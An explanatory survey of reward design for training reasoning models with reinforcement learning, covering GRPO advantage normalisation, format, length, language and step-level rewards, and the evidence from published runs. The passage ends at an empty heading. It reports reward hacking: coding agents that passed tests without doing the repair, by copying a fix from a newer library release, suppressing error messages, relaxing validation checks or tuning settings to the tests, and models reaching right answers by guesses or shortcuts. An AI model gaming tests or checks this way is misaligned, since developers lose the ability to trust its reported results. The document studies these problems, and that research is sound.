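# Format, length and step-level rewards in the training of reasoning models

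## How reasoning models are trained by reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. The trace sometimes runs to many pages. Developers teach models to write useful traces largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks and rewards the result, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Developers often add further terms, such as a reward for a tidy layout or a short answer, but they disagree about whether these terms improve the reasoning, damage it or have no effect.

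### From a problem to a score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. Given a problem and the text it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches its token limit.

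Because sampling is random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and the training method depends on this variation. The trainer samples several complete attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem and compares them with one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one of the best-known reasoning models, sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per training step. Each rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, or 65,536 later in training.

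A verifier then scores each rollout. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with the known one, and the model has to put that answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so the verifier can find it. For programming, it runs the code against a suite of tests. The score, called the outcome reward, is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and it depends only on the final result. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), distinguishes this from the older method of preference tuning, in which the judge is a model trained to stand in for human taste rather than a program. Training with outcome rewards can produce large gains. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way without first showing it worked solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

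An auxiliary reward is any term that the developer adds to the outcome reward. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with one, although the paper's introduction describes a reward based only on correctness. It rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning in designated tags and had the same weight as the correctness reward.

The model can also learn to raise each added reward term without improving the behaviour that the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek chose not to use trained reward models on reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models hack them in large training runs. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

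### From a score to a change in the model

A reward of 1 means little in isolation, since on an easy problem nearly every rollout gets it. The optimiser needs to know whether a rollout did better than expected. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the rest of the group as the yardstick. Each rollout gets an advantage:

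advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation is the square root of the rewards' average squared distance from their mean, and it measures how spread out they are. The optimiser then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one, with a larger change the further the advantage is from zero. With an outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a sound step in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the mistake. GRPO also clips each update, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount at once. In its standard form, it also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

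If four of eight rollouts are right and four are wrong, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

If only one of the eight answers is right, the mean drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general formula: with k right answers in a group of G, a right answer gets √((G−k)/k) and a wrong one −√(k/(G−k)). The rarer right answers are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. This is desirable when the model has found a real solution to a hard problem, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) objects that a lucky guess gets the same large advantage.

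The figure of 2.65 is √7, the highest value any rollout in a group of eight can have, whatever the rewards are. Suppose one rollout's reward in a group of G is d above the mean. The other G−1 rewards must then fall a total of d below the mean, and the standard deviation is smallest when they share that shortfall equally. In that case the standard deviation is d/√(G−1), and dividing d by it gives √(G−1). The limit is therefore 3.87 for a group of 16 and 7.94 for a group of 64. Some software uses the "sample" standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G−1 instead of G. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) gives the corresponding limit as (G−1)/√G, or 2.47 for a group of eight.

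The ceiling does not depend on d, so it is the same whether the rewards differ by a thousand points or by a thousandth of a point.

### When every rollout gets the same mark

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Generating the group then uses computing time but provides no training signal.

Groups are often unanimous, meaning that every rollout is correct or every rollout is wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability of this as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem and G is the number of rollouts in the group. At p = 0.95 and eight rollouts, about two groups in three are unanimous. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share at 44% for groups of eight. The share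 tends to grow as the model improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that zero-advantage samples, which come from unanimous groups, rose from about 40% to 69% during the training of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters.

If all eight rollouts are correct and the developer adds a reward of 0.01 for brevity, which four of them earn, the rewards are 1.01 and 1.00, with a mean of 1.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the brief answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, the same advantages that right and wrong answers received in the previous example. Once correctness is tied, a brevity reward one-hundredth the size of the correctness reward therefore affects the advantages as much as correctness did. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports this problem with length penalties. Because the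 advantages in a group sum to zero, some correct but longer-than-average rollouts may get negative advantages however the developer tunes the penalty, for instance when 15 of 16 rollouts are correct.

The effect looks worse in a group where all eight rollouts give wrong answers. Four of them use the required layout and earn 0.01 for it, while the other four earn 0. The standard deviation is again 0.005 and the advantages are again +1 and −1, so the optimiser raises the probability of four wrong answers because they have the required tags.

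Making the bonus smaller does not solve the problem, as Gwak and Ritter (2026) show in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. In a tied group, subtracting the mean removes the shared outcome reward. The bonus coefficient then multiplies both the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator, so it cancels. However, software usually adds a tiny constant such as 0.000001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so a bonus does fade once the spread it creates is about that small. One deviating rollout is enough to cause the problem. According to the calculation in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), if seven rewards in a group of eight are equal and one is slightly higher, the higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the rest get −0.35 (using the sample standard deviation), the same as for one correct answer among seven wrong ones.

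In a group that mixes correct and wrong answers, the bonus has little effect. If four answers are correct, two of them brief, and four are wrong, the advantages are 1.01 for the brief correct answers, 0.99 for the long correct ones and −1.00 for the wrong ones. The gap between a brief and a long correct answer is 0.02, compared with 2 in the tied group.

Some variants of GRPO omit the division. Liu and colleagues proposed one, Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean. The last column below shows the effect on the four groups.

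| Group of eight | Rewards | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | 1 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| All right, four brief | 1.01 / 1.00 | +1 / −1 | +0.005 / −0.005 |
| All wrong, four in the right format | 0.01 / 0 | +1 / −1 | +0.005 / −0.005 |
| Four right (two of them brief), four wrong | 1.01 / 1.00 / 0 | +1.01 / +0.99 / −1.00 | +0.508 / +0.498 / −0.503 |

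Liu and colleagues object instead that the division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. They also removed a second division, by rollout length, because it reduces the penalty per token for a wrong answer as the answer gets longer. This favours long wrong answers even when the reward has no term for length. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the first division and discards groups whose rewards are all the same. When there is an auxiliary reward, the effect of this filter depends on whether it uses the total reward or correctness alone. If all the answers in a group are correct, or all are wrong, a filter on correctness discards the group, but a filter on total reward keeps it if the auxiliary rewards differ by as little as 0.01.

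Wang ran the most direct test of how much damage this does in a real run. An agent worked through household tasks in a text simulator called ALFWorld, earning 10 points for success and a small extra reward for how well it predicted what it would observe next. Every run that used this extra reward with the ordinary division failed. The ALFWorld runs collapsed, meaning that accuracy fell sharply and stayed low, and they ended with almost perfect predictions and a success rate near zero. This happened with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the extra reward, as expected if the coefficient cancels out. When Wang removed the division and changed nothing else, the agent did as well as one trained without the extra reward.

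The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its set-up was harsher than the eight-rollout example. The software normalised over all the steps of four rollouts together, up to 200 values, which raises the maximum advantage from 1.5 to about 14. The comparison runs did not collapse, although they also had a small auxiliary term, a penalty for invalid actions, in groups where every rollout was wrong. The tie amplifies the auxiliary term, but whether training then collapses seems to depend on whether the model can keep raising that term without solving anything.

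The evidence on the division itself, apart from any auxiliary reward, is mixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants of GRPO, with and without the division, on a one-billion-parameter model and school arithmetic problems, and found final accuracies within 4 percentage points of one another. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. It reports average accuracy of 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but 0.84 without and 0.86 with for a model twice the size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) makes a theoretical case against the division, deriving that problems whose rewards barely differ get disproportionately noisy updates.

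Tied groups can be a hazard, but they are wasted without an auxiliary reward, and a well-chosen one could make them useful for training. Gwak and Ritter tried this with a small model and 30 competition problems, using a majority vote among the rollouts instead of a verifier. They gave rollouts that agreed with the majority a bonus of up to 0.05, depending on the pattern of the model's uncertainty along the trace. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.08 percentage points higher than with the same training without the bonus, though both the gain and the experiment were small. They also warn that an advantage doesn't by itself measure how much the model changes, because the change also depends on the gradients, the clipping and the penalty on drift.

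### Five additions and three views

The auxiliary rewards in use fall into five kinds.

- A format reward pays for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags or layout.
- A length penalty lowers the reward as the number of tokens grows, or, in the form of a token budget, once the count passes a target or limit.
- Partial credit pays for achieving part of a task, such as passing some of the tests.
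- A step-level reward scores the single steps of the trace, usually with a process reward model trained for the purpose.
- A tool-use reward pays for calling a search engine, a calculator or some other outside program.

Developers combine different kinds of reward. For example, the code-writing experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) score a program from 0 to 1 based on its test results, and subtract 0.25 if the response contains no code.

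One view is that developers should leave out rewards for format, length and individual steps, because rewarding anything other than a correct result gives the model a way to gain reward without solving the problem. Giving these rewards a small weight does not prevent this. When all the answers in a group tie on correctness, the other rewards alone determine which answers training favors.

Others argue that rewarding only correctness leaves too much out. *PAPO* points out that a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess get the same advantage if both reach the right answer. The outcome reward may also provide no useful signal on hard problems. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from if the model never samples a correct answer. Developers also want things besides accuracy. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning trace in one language, found that it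 slightly reduced performance, and kept it because it made the trace readable.

A third proposal, called gating, is to give auxiliary rewards only when the answer is right. This fixes the problem in the all-wrong group, since no failed rollout can earn the format bonus. The problem remains in the all-right group, where all eight rollouts pass the gate and normalisation still turns the 0.01 brevity bonus into +1 and −1. Some designs normalise each reward separately before adding them, but this doesn't help either, because dividing the brevity bonus by its own standard deviation gives the same +1 and −1.

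Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can at least partly answer. Does a format bonus teach a model anything beyond the format? Does a length penalty remove padding or reasoning, and does the shorter trace still show how the model reached its answer? How often does partial credit lead to full solutions, and how often does the model settle for the easy points? What do step scores add to a check on the final answer, and how reliable are they once a model starts to optimise against them? Do rewards for tool calls teach a model to search only when it needs to, or simply to search more often? The case for gating depends on a further open question, which is whether any of these designs keeps correctness the priority over a whole training run.

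## The view that correct answers are reward enough

According to this view, a developer who can check a model's final answer should reward only correctness. Any further reward term gives the optimiser something else to increase. A model rewarded only for results can learn on its own how to lay out its reasoning, how long to think and when to check a step. The open training runs that tested this idea took DeepSeek-R1-Zero as their starting point.

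### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

DeepSeek scored R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules because its researchers had seen reward hacking with learned reward models. A learned reward model predicts scores from examples, so it makes mistakes, and an optimiser that samples millions of rollouts will tend to find the outputs the model overrates. The developer can retrain the reward model on those outputs, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists this as a further objection, because retraining takes substantial computing power and complicates the training pipeline. The company ruled out reward models that score whole answers as well as those that score single steps.

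DeepSeek did use learned rewards where it had no verifier. To train its later model, DeepSeek-R1, on general questions, it used one reward model for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, and another for safety, trained on 106,000 labelled examples. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. So its case against learned rewards is strongest for tasks like mathematics, where a program can score the answers.

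DeepSeek also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might limit a model, so it gave R1-Zero no worked solutions and prescribed only the layout of the response. During training, the traces grew steadily longer and the model increasingly reviewed its work, although the reward had no term for either.

R1-Zero, the best-known example of this view, isn't a pure one, because its reward gave equal weight to format and correctness. If each term is worth one point, a wrong answer in the right tags scores the same as a correct answer without them. The format term matters less once the model has learned the layout, because when every rollout in a group earns the format point, only correctness affects the advantages. If R1-Zero used the tags consistently, it may have spent much of its training on what was in effect an outcome reward.

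### Runs that rewarded only the answer

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, removed the format reward. Their reward was 1 if the text inside the answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They called this rule "not only sufficient but optimal", arguing that a minimal reward leaves no room for hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, on about 129,000 problems in mathematics and reasoning. The models still adopted the required layout quickly.

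The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored slightly higher than the one DeepSeek trained from the same base. It reached 48.1% against 47.0% on AIME 2024, 92.2% against 91.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 55.5% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hu and colleagues also report needing only a tenth of the training steps, but each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts, whereas DeepSeek's published figure for R1-Zero itself is 512.

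These results are stronger evidence that rewarding correct answers is sufficient than that it is optimal. The two models differed in training data and algorithm as well as reward. Hu and colleagues used PPO, an older method with a second network, while DeepSeek used GRPO. The evidence against richer rewards comes from preliminary experiments, in which Hu and colleagues found complicated reward functions unnecessary and open to hacking, but they give no figures for a matched run with a format term. They also normalised advantages over the whole batch, so a small bonus wouldn't get the boost that GRPO gives it when all the answers in a group have the same correctness score.

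Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a wider range of models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They used GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0 on ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They trained each model on only about 8,000 problems from two standard collections of school and competition mathematics. They left out a format reward because they had found that strict format rewards discourage exploration, especially in models that are poor at following instructions.

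Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten models. The smallest gain was 8.8 percentage points, for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the largest was 22.3 points, for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 10.6% to 22.0%. The results for models other than Qwen matter because Qwen base models already follow instructions well and often check their own work before any reinforcement learning, so a success with Qwen alone could be due more to the model than to the reward.

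Zeng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify reasoning behaviours in the traces. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none of the responses to about half. The larger Qwen models changed little because they showed these behaviours from the start. An outcome reward can therefore lead a model to check its steps even when the checks themselves aren't rewarded.

Mistral-7B's results were less encouraging. The outcome reward raised its average accuracy from 5.3% to 18.6%, but many of its responses hit the token limit, and these contained incoherent text in several languages.

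### When a format reward would be redundant

Developers continued to use minimal rewards in 2026, including for tasks with a much stricter layout. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in rounds. Each round ends with either a conclusion or a summary inside special tags. The next round starts with only the question and that summary, so the model has less text to process. If the software can't find a valid summary, the attempt ends and the verifier checks the model's last output.

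Yan and colleagues included no format term in the reward. One would add little, because a malformed summary already loses the model the outcome reward. It ends the attempt, usually before the model has reached an answer. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three break the format, two finish with a wrong answer and three finish with the right one. The three correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so the optimiser makes the malformed rollouts less likely without a format term.

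This only works if the model gets some rollouts right. If all eight fail, a broken summary gets the same outcome reward as a well-formed attempt with an algebra mistake. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem with a "cold start", in which the model learns to imitate examples in the required format through supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. They consider this stage practically indispensable because a model without it rarely writes usable summaries and so seldom earns any reward. Their method therefore still teaches the format, but through examples.

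Some format rewards are not redundant in this way. DeepSeek rewarded its model for putting tags around its reasoning. The verifier could find the answer without these tags, so an outcome reward alone would give the model no direct reason to use them. DeepSeek wanted them because they made the reasoning easier to identify and study.

Yan and colleagues raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks from 44.1% to 54.0% by rewarding only correctness. When they also gave correct answers a higher reward for taking fewer rounds, accuracy reached only 50.6%, but the model used about half as many tokens as the one trained on correctness alone.

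They also found that an outcome reward doesn't guarantee stable training. In a comparison run with ordinary single-pass reasoning, they skipped the cold start. Accuracy rose during the first half of training and then collapsed, and a second run with the same settings failed in the same way. Neither run used an auxiliary reward that could have caused the collapse. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo* also skipped the cold start but report large gains, so its absence can't fully explain the failures.

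### Can a reward for the final verdict teach a model about steps?

One objection to outcome rewards is that they don't show which steps were right or wrong. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) offers a theoretical reply. Unlike in the settings above, the model judges solutions instead of producing them. It reads a problem and a finished solution, thinks in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels.

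The theorem measures information in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. It gives a minimum for how much the written thought must reveal about the validity of the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

D is the true verdict, R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it generates any text, and Y is the list of true labels for whether each step is valid. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the verdict given R alone, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that would remain if Y were also known. P_e is how often the model's final verdict is wrong, and H_b converts that error rate into bits.

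If the final verdict is usually right, the thought must have supplied most of the information about it that was missing beforehand. The proof quantifies this with Fano's inequality, which links error rates to uncertainty. It then shows that this information about the verdict must also be information about the steps, except for any part of the verdict that the steps don't determine.

The guarantee therefore needs three conditions, and it weakens or disappears when any of them fails. The numbers below are illustrative.

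| Case | H(D \| R) | H_b(P_e) | H(D \| Y, R) | Guaranteed bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold (10% errors) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| The model can mostly guess the verdict before thinking | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.10 | none |
| Training leaves the judge unreliable (30% errors) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Valid steps don't settle whether the solution succeeds | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 | none |

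A model can guess the right verdict without examining the steps when the input contains a shortcut, such as a surface feature that wrong solutions tend to share. In mathematics, the outcome usually reflects whether the steps were valid, because an invalid step tends to spoil the answer. This link is weaker for agents that carry out tasks with tools. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every action it did take was reasonable.

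The experiments mostly follow this pattern. Fan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong. They tested it on ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first faulty step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one. Its F1 score, which combines accuracy on faulty and sound solutions, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On a similar test with agents, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The improvement depended on the model writing out its reasoning first. Training raised a related model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it could think before labelling, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output its labels directly.

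A weak model may also fail to turn useful information into sound step-by-step judgements. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, quickly became better at predicting whether a solution was correct, but its ability to find the faulty step peaked early and then declined.

The theorem guarantees less than these experiments might suggest. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so the guarantee is also limited to one bit, however many steps a solution has. A thought could satisfy it by revealing only that some step was wrong, without locating the mistake. The evidence that models learn to locate mistakes comes from ProcessBench. The theorem also doesn't cover models that solve problems themselves, which is the usual case when training reasoning models. Such a model can reach the right answer through a faulty step and still earn the full reward.

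### What an outcome-only reward still contains

Even a reward of 1 or 0 depends on the developer's choices as well as on correctness. One choice is how the answer parser, a part of the verifier, finds the answer in the response. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a correct answer outside the answer tags scores 0, so the correctness check includes a format requirement. The verifier's limits also affect what the model learns from. Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions because their scoring rules couldn't grade them reliably. In *InftyThink+*, an answer scores 0 if the verifier can't confirm it within a time limit.

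The prompt template can partly replace a format reward. Hu and colleagues' template specifies the layout and the position of the answer, and ends with the opening reasoning tag. They found that even an untrained base model usually produced well-formed responses to it. Zeng and colleagues found that complex prompts often made training unstable for models that were poor at following instructions, and gave four of their ten models simpler prompts.

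A token limit acts as a crude length penalty, because a model that reaches it before giving its answer scores 0. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit after 8,200 training steps, both accuracy and response length jumped. Yan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied the maximum number of rounds. Models with a limit of three settled at about two rounds per problem, while those with a limit of ten used five or six and were generally more accurate.

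The training algorithm can also favour certain lengths. Standard GRPO does so because it divides each rollout's loss by its length, a step that Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in an answer of 100 tokens but only −0.001 in one of 1,000, so the longer answer is discouraged less per token. For correct answers the bias favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push. Yan and colleagues instead average over all the tokens in a group, so that each token counts equally regardless of rollout length.

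PPO's discount factor, a setting that reduces the value of later rewards, has the opposite effect. At 0.999 per token, a reward at the end of a 5,000-token response is worth less than 1% of its full value at the first token. Hu and colleagues found that values below 1 shortened responses and limited accuracy, so they set the factor to exactly 1. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, which some implementations subtract from the reward. In their comparison, the runs without that penalty produced longer responses and had the best average accuracy.

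## The view that correctness alone leaves too much out

An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, gives no training signal on problems the model never solves. When the model does succeed, the reward is the same whether the trace is short or ten times as long, whether the text is readable or mixes languages, and whether the model proved the answer or guessed it. An outcome reward may also fail to encourage a model to try a tool it rarely uses.

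Developers can accept any one of these five reasons for auxiliary rewards without accepting the others, and the reasons need different evidence. Rewards that supply a missing signal or encourage tool use are meant to raise accuracy, so a fall in accuracy counts against them. A reward for brevity or readability may be worth having even if accuracy drops slightly.

### Problems the model never solves

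If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no correct answer with probability (1−p)^G. For a group of eight, that is 92% when the success rate is 1% and 43% when it is 10%. Larger groups are less often empty:

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 28% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% | under 0.001% |

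At a 1% success rate and eight rollouts per group, the developer generates about 13 groups, or just over 100 rollouts, for each group that contains a correct answer.

One remedy is to sample more rollouts per problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists 128 for tool-use training and eight for instruction following. Another is to skip the empty groups, as the Chinese company Xiaomi does in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). With either remedy, the model still learns nothing about a problem it has no real chance of solving.

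Auxiliary rewards can instead rank failed attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes agents whose plans a program can check against separate constraints. Training makes five passes through the problems. The reward is a sum of sub-scores for the first two passes, an intermediate reward for the next two, and a reward for complete success only in the last. Early in training, the plans that satisfy more constraints can therefore get a positive advantage among eight failed plans, and the later passes remove the incentive to settle for partial success.

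*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) uses length as the extra signal. Its reward penalises wrong answers that are shorter than a target length and does not change the score of correct ones. The target is the original model's length on that problem plus a fixed increment. Suppose the original model wrote 2,000 tokens and the increment is 500. If all eight answers are wrong, and four reach 2,500 tokens while four stop at 2,000, standard GRPO gives the longer ones +1 and the shorter ones −1. The same amplification makes a tiny format bonus dangerous in a tied group, but here it is used deliberately. The penalty helps only if longer attempts are more likely to find a solution, because the reward doesn't measure how close each wrong answer came.

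### Long traces and their cost

Each step of Xiaomi's training run used about 25,000 rollouts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million, 43.8% of which went to generating rollouts.

Long traces also make users wait longer and pay more. In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI code editor company Cursor describes a penalty on tokens, tool calls and turns. It is meant to make the model answer easy requests quickly but still think at length about hard ones. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) pursues the same aim by weakening the penalty on difficult problems.

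According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's models offer three modes, from quick answers to maximum effort, and the company trained each with a different length penalty and context window. An outcome reward alone would not give the developer this control over how much a model writes.

Rewarding shorter responses can make a model lose useful reasoning along with the padding. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), on a model for controlling robots, compares limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per rollout, all with a reward for staying within a token budget. Responses became shorter in every run, but the 4,000-token limit substantially reduced performance on complex reasoning. Xiaomi's models also generally used more tokens as their benchmark scores rose, even though their training included a length penalty.

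*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) says that the length reward used to train Kimi k1.5, an earlier reasoning model from Moonshot AI, favours shorter responses whether or not they are correct. The paper warns that a model could exploit this by writing short answers just to earn the reward.

### Reasoning in mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in a single trace. Its base model had learned from text in several languages, and its reward had no term for staying in one language. DeepSeek saw this as a defect because people found the traces hard to read.

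For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style and trained the model to imitate them. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If the target is English and 900 of a trace's 1,000 words are English, the language-consistency reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this to the rest of the reward even when the answer was wrong. A wrong answer in consistent English could therefore score higher than an equally wrong one in mixed languages.

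To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without the term. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that consistency gradually deteriorated without the term and stayed stable with it. With the term, accuracy was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. DeepSeek plotted these results as curves and gave no figure for the drop in coding accuracy.

The experiment is also evidence about whether examples can replace an auxiliary reward, as they did for the layout in Yan and colleagues' system. DeepSeek's smaller model learned from the same examples as R1, but its language still drifted once reinforcement learning began. The outcome reward preserved the layout in Yan and colleagues' models because breaking it usually meant missing the correct answer, but it did not prevent the drift in language because a model can change language and still answer correctly.

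The size of the performance loss for R1 itself is uncertain, because that model is nearly a hundred times larger than the one in the experiment. The reward is also a narrow measure of readability because it only counts words in the right language, and a trace written entirely in English can still be impossible to follow.

### Right answers by invalid routes

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied how often models take shortcuts on difficult science problems. They count a solution as a shortcut if it uses a search, a guess or an unsupported claim in place of the step the problem was designed to test. In one case, a model had to find a formula for a sequence. It listed the first few terms and, because they seemed to resemble a familiar type of sequence, guessed that the constant in the formula was the golden ratio.

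The main test covered 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 judged the solutions by majority vote, without seeing the reference answers. No model judged its own work, so when one of the three had written a solution, the other two had to agree before it counted as a shortcut.

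The panel flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. The panel flagged only 2.2% of a separate set of 603 solutions to easy problems. Among the correct answers in the main test, GPT-4.1, an older and much weaker model, had the highest share of shortcuts at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest at 8.2%.

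Ren and colleagues checked the panel against 300 solutions, each labelled by one specialist with a doctorate. The panel agreed with the specialists 75.4% of the time. It missed 39% of the shortcuts they found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, but whether they are depends on how common shortcuts are. If those error rates held everywhere, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were really shortcuts. The low rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, but the exact percentages for the stronger models still warrant caution.

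The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the sixth root and tested nearby numbers until it found a match. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves the answer is right, and a developer might reasonably want to reward that solution.

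Ren and colleagues then tested whether three models could solve the problems properly when told not to take shortcuts and allowed to decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 came from shortcuts and 3.4 from solutions the panel had considered sound.

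None of this shows that outcome rewards caused the shortcuts. Ren and colleagues offer that link as a conjecture, "without claiming causality", and propose a controlled training experiment to test it. They reason that a guess might earn the reward, while giving up earns nothing. They studied finished models and did not vary the training reward. Their comparison of successive versions doesn't show a steady increase either. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three Gemini versions. In Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2%.

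Rewarding correct steps might not solve the problem, because a shortcut can consist of correct steps. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with correct answers. It found no error in 14.7% of the shortcuts and flagged local slips in 53.0% of the properly derived solutions.

Xiaomi's coding experiments come closer to testing the training reward. Its agents earned a reward when their code passed a set of tests, and some found ways to pass without doing the repair themselves. One agent, asked to fix a bug in a program called pytest, installed a newer release and inspected its source code for the fix. Xiaomi responded partly by removing leaked solutions from the environment and blocking network access. These changes are compatible with a pure outcome reward, since they make the tests harder to cheat.

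Xiaomi also gave better passing attempts more credit. A grading model compares the attempts at a problem and ranks the successful ones by quality. The software then moves some of the positive advantage from the poorer successful attempts to the better ones. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and each starts with an advantage of +0.5. If the grader gives two of them a quality factor of 1 and the other two 0.5, the better pair ends up with +0.67 each and the poorer pair with +0.33 each. The total stays the same, and the failed attempts remain at −0.5.

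Xiaomi compared coding runs with and without this grading. Without it, responses quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and improvements in the pass rate became hard to sustain. Audits found that models trained without it increasingly suppressed error messages, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specifically for the tests. Models trained with it tended to write smaller, more precise changes. Xiaomi gives no rates for these differences in behaviour, but the comparison does link them to the change in training.

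### Tools left unused

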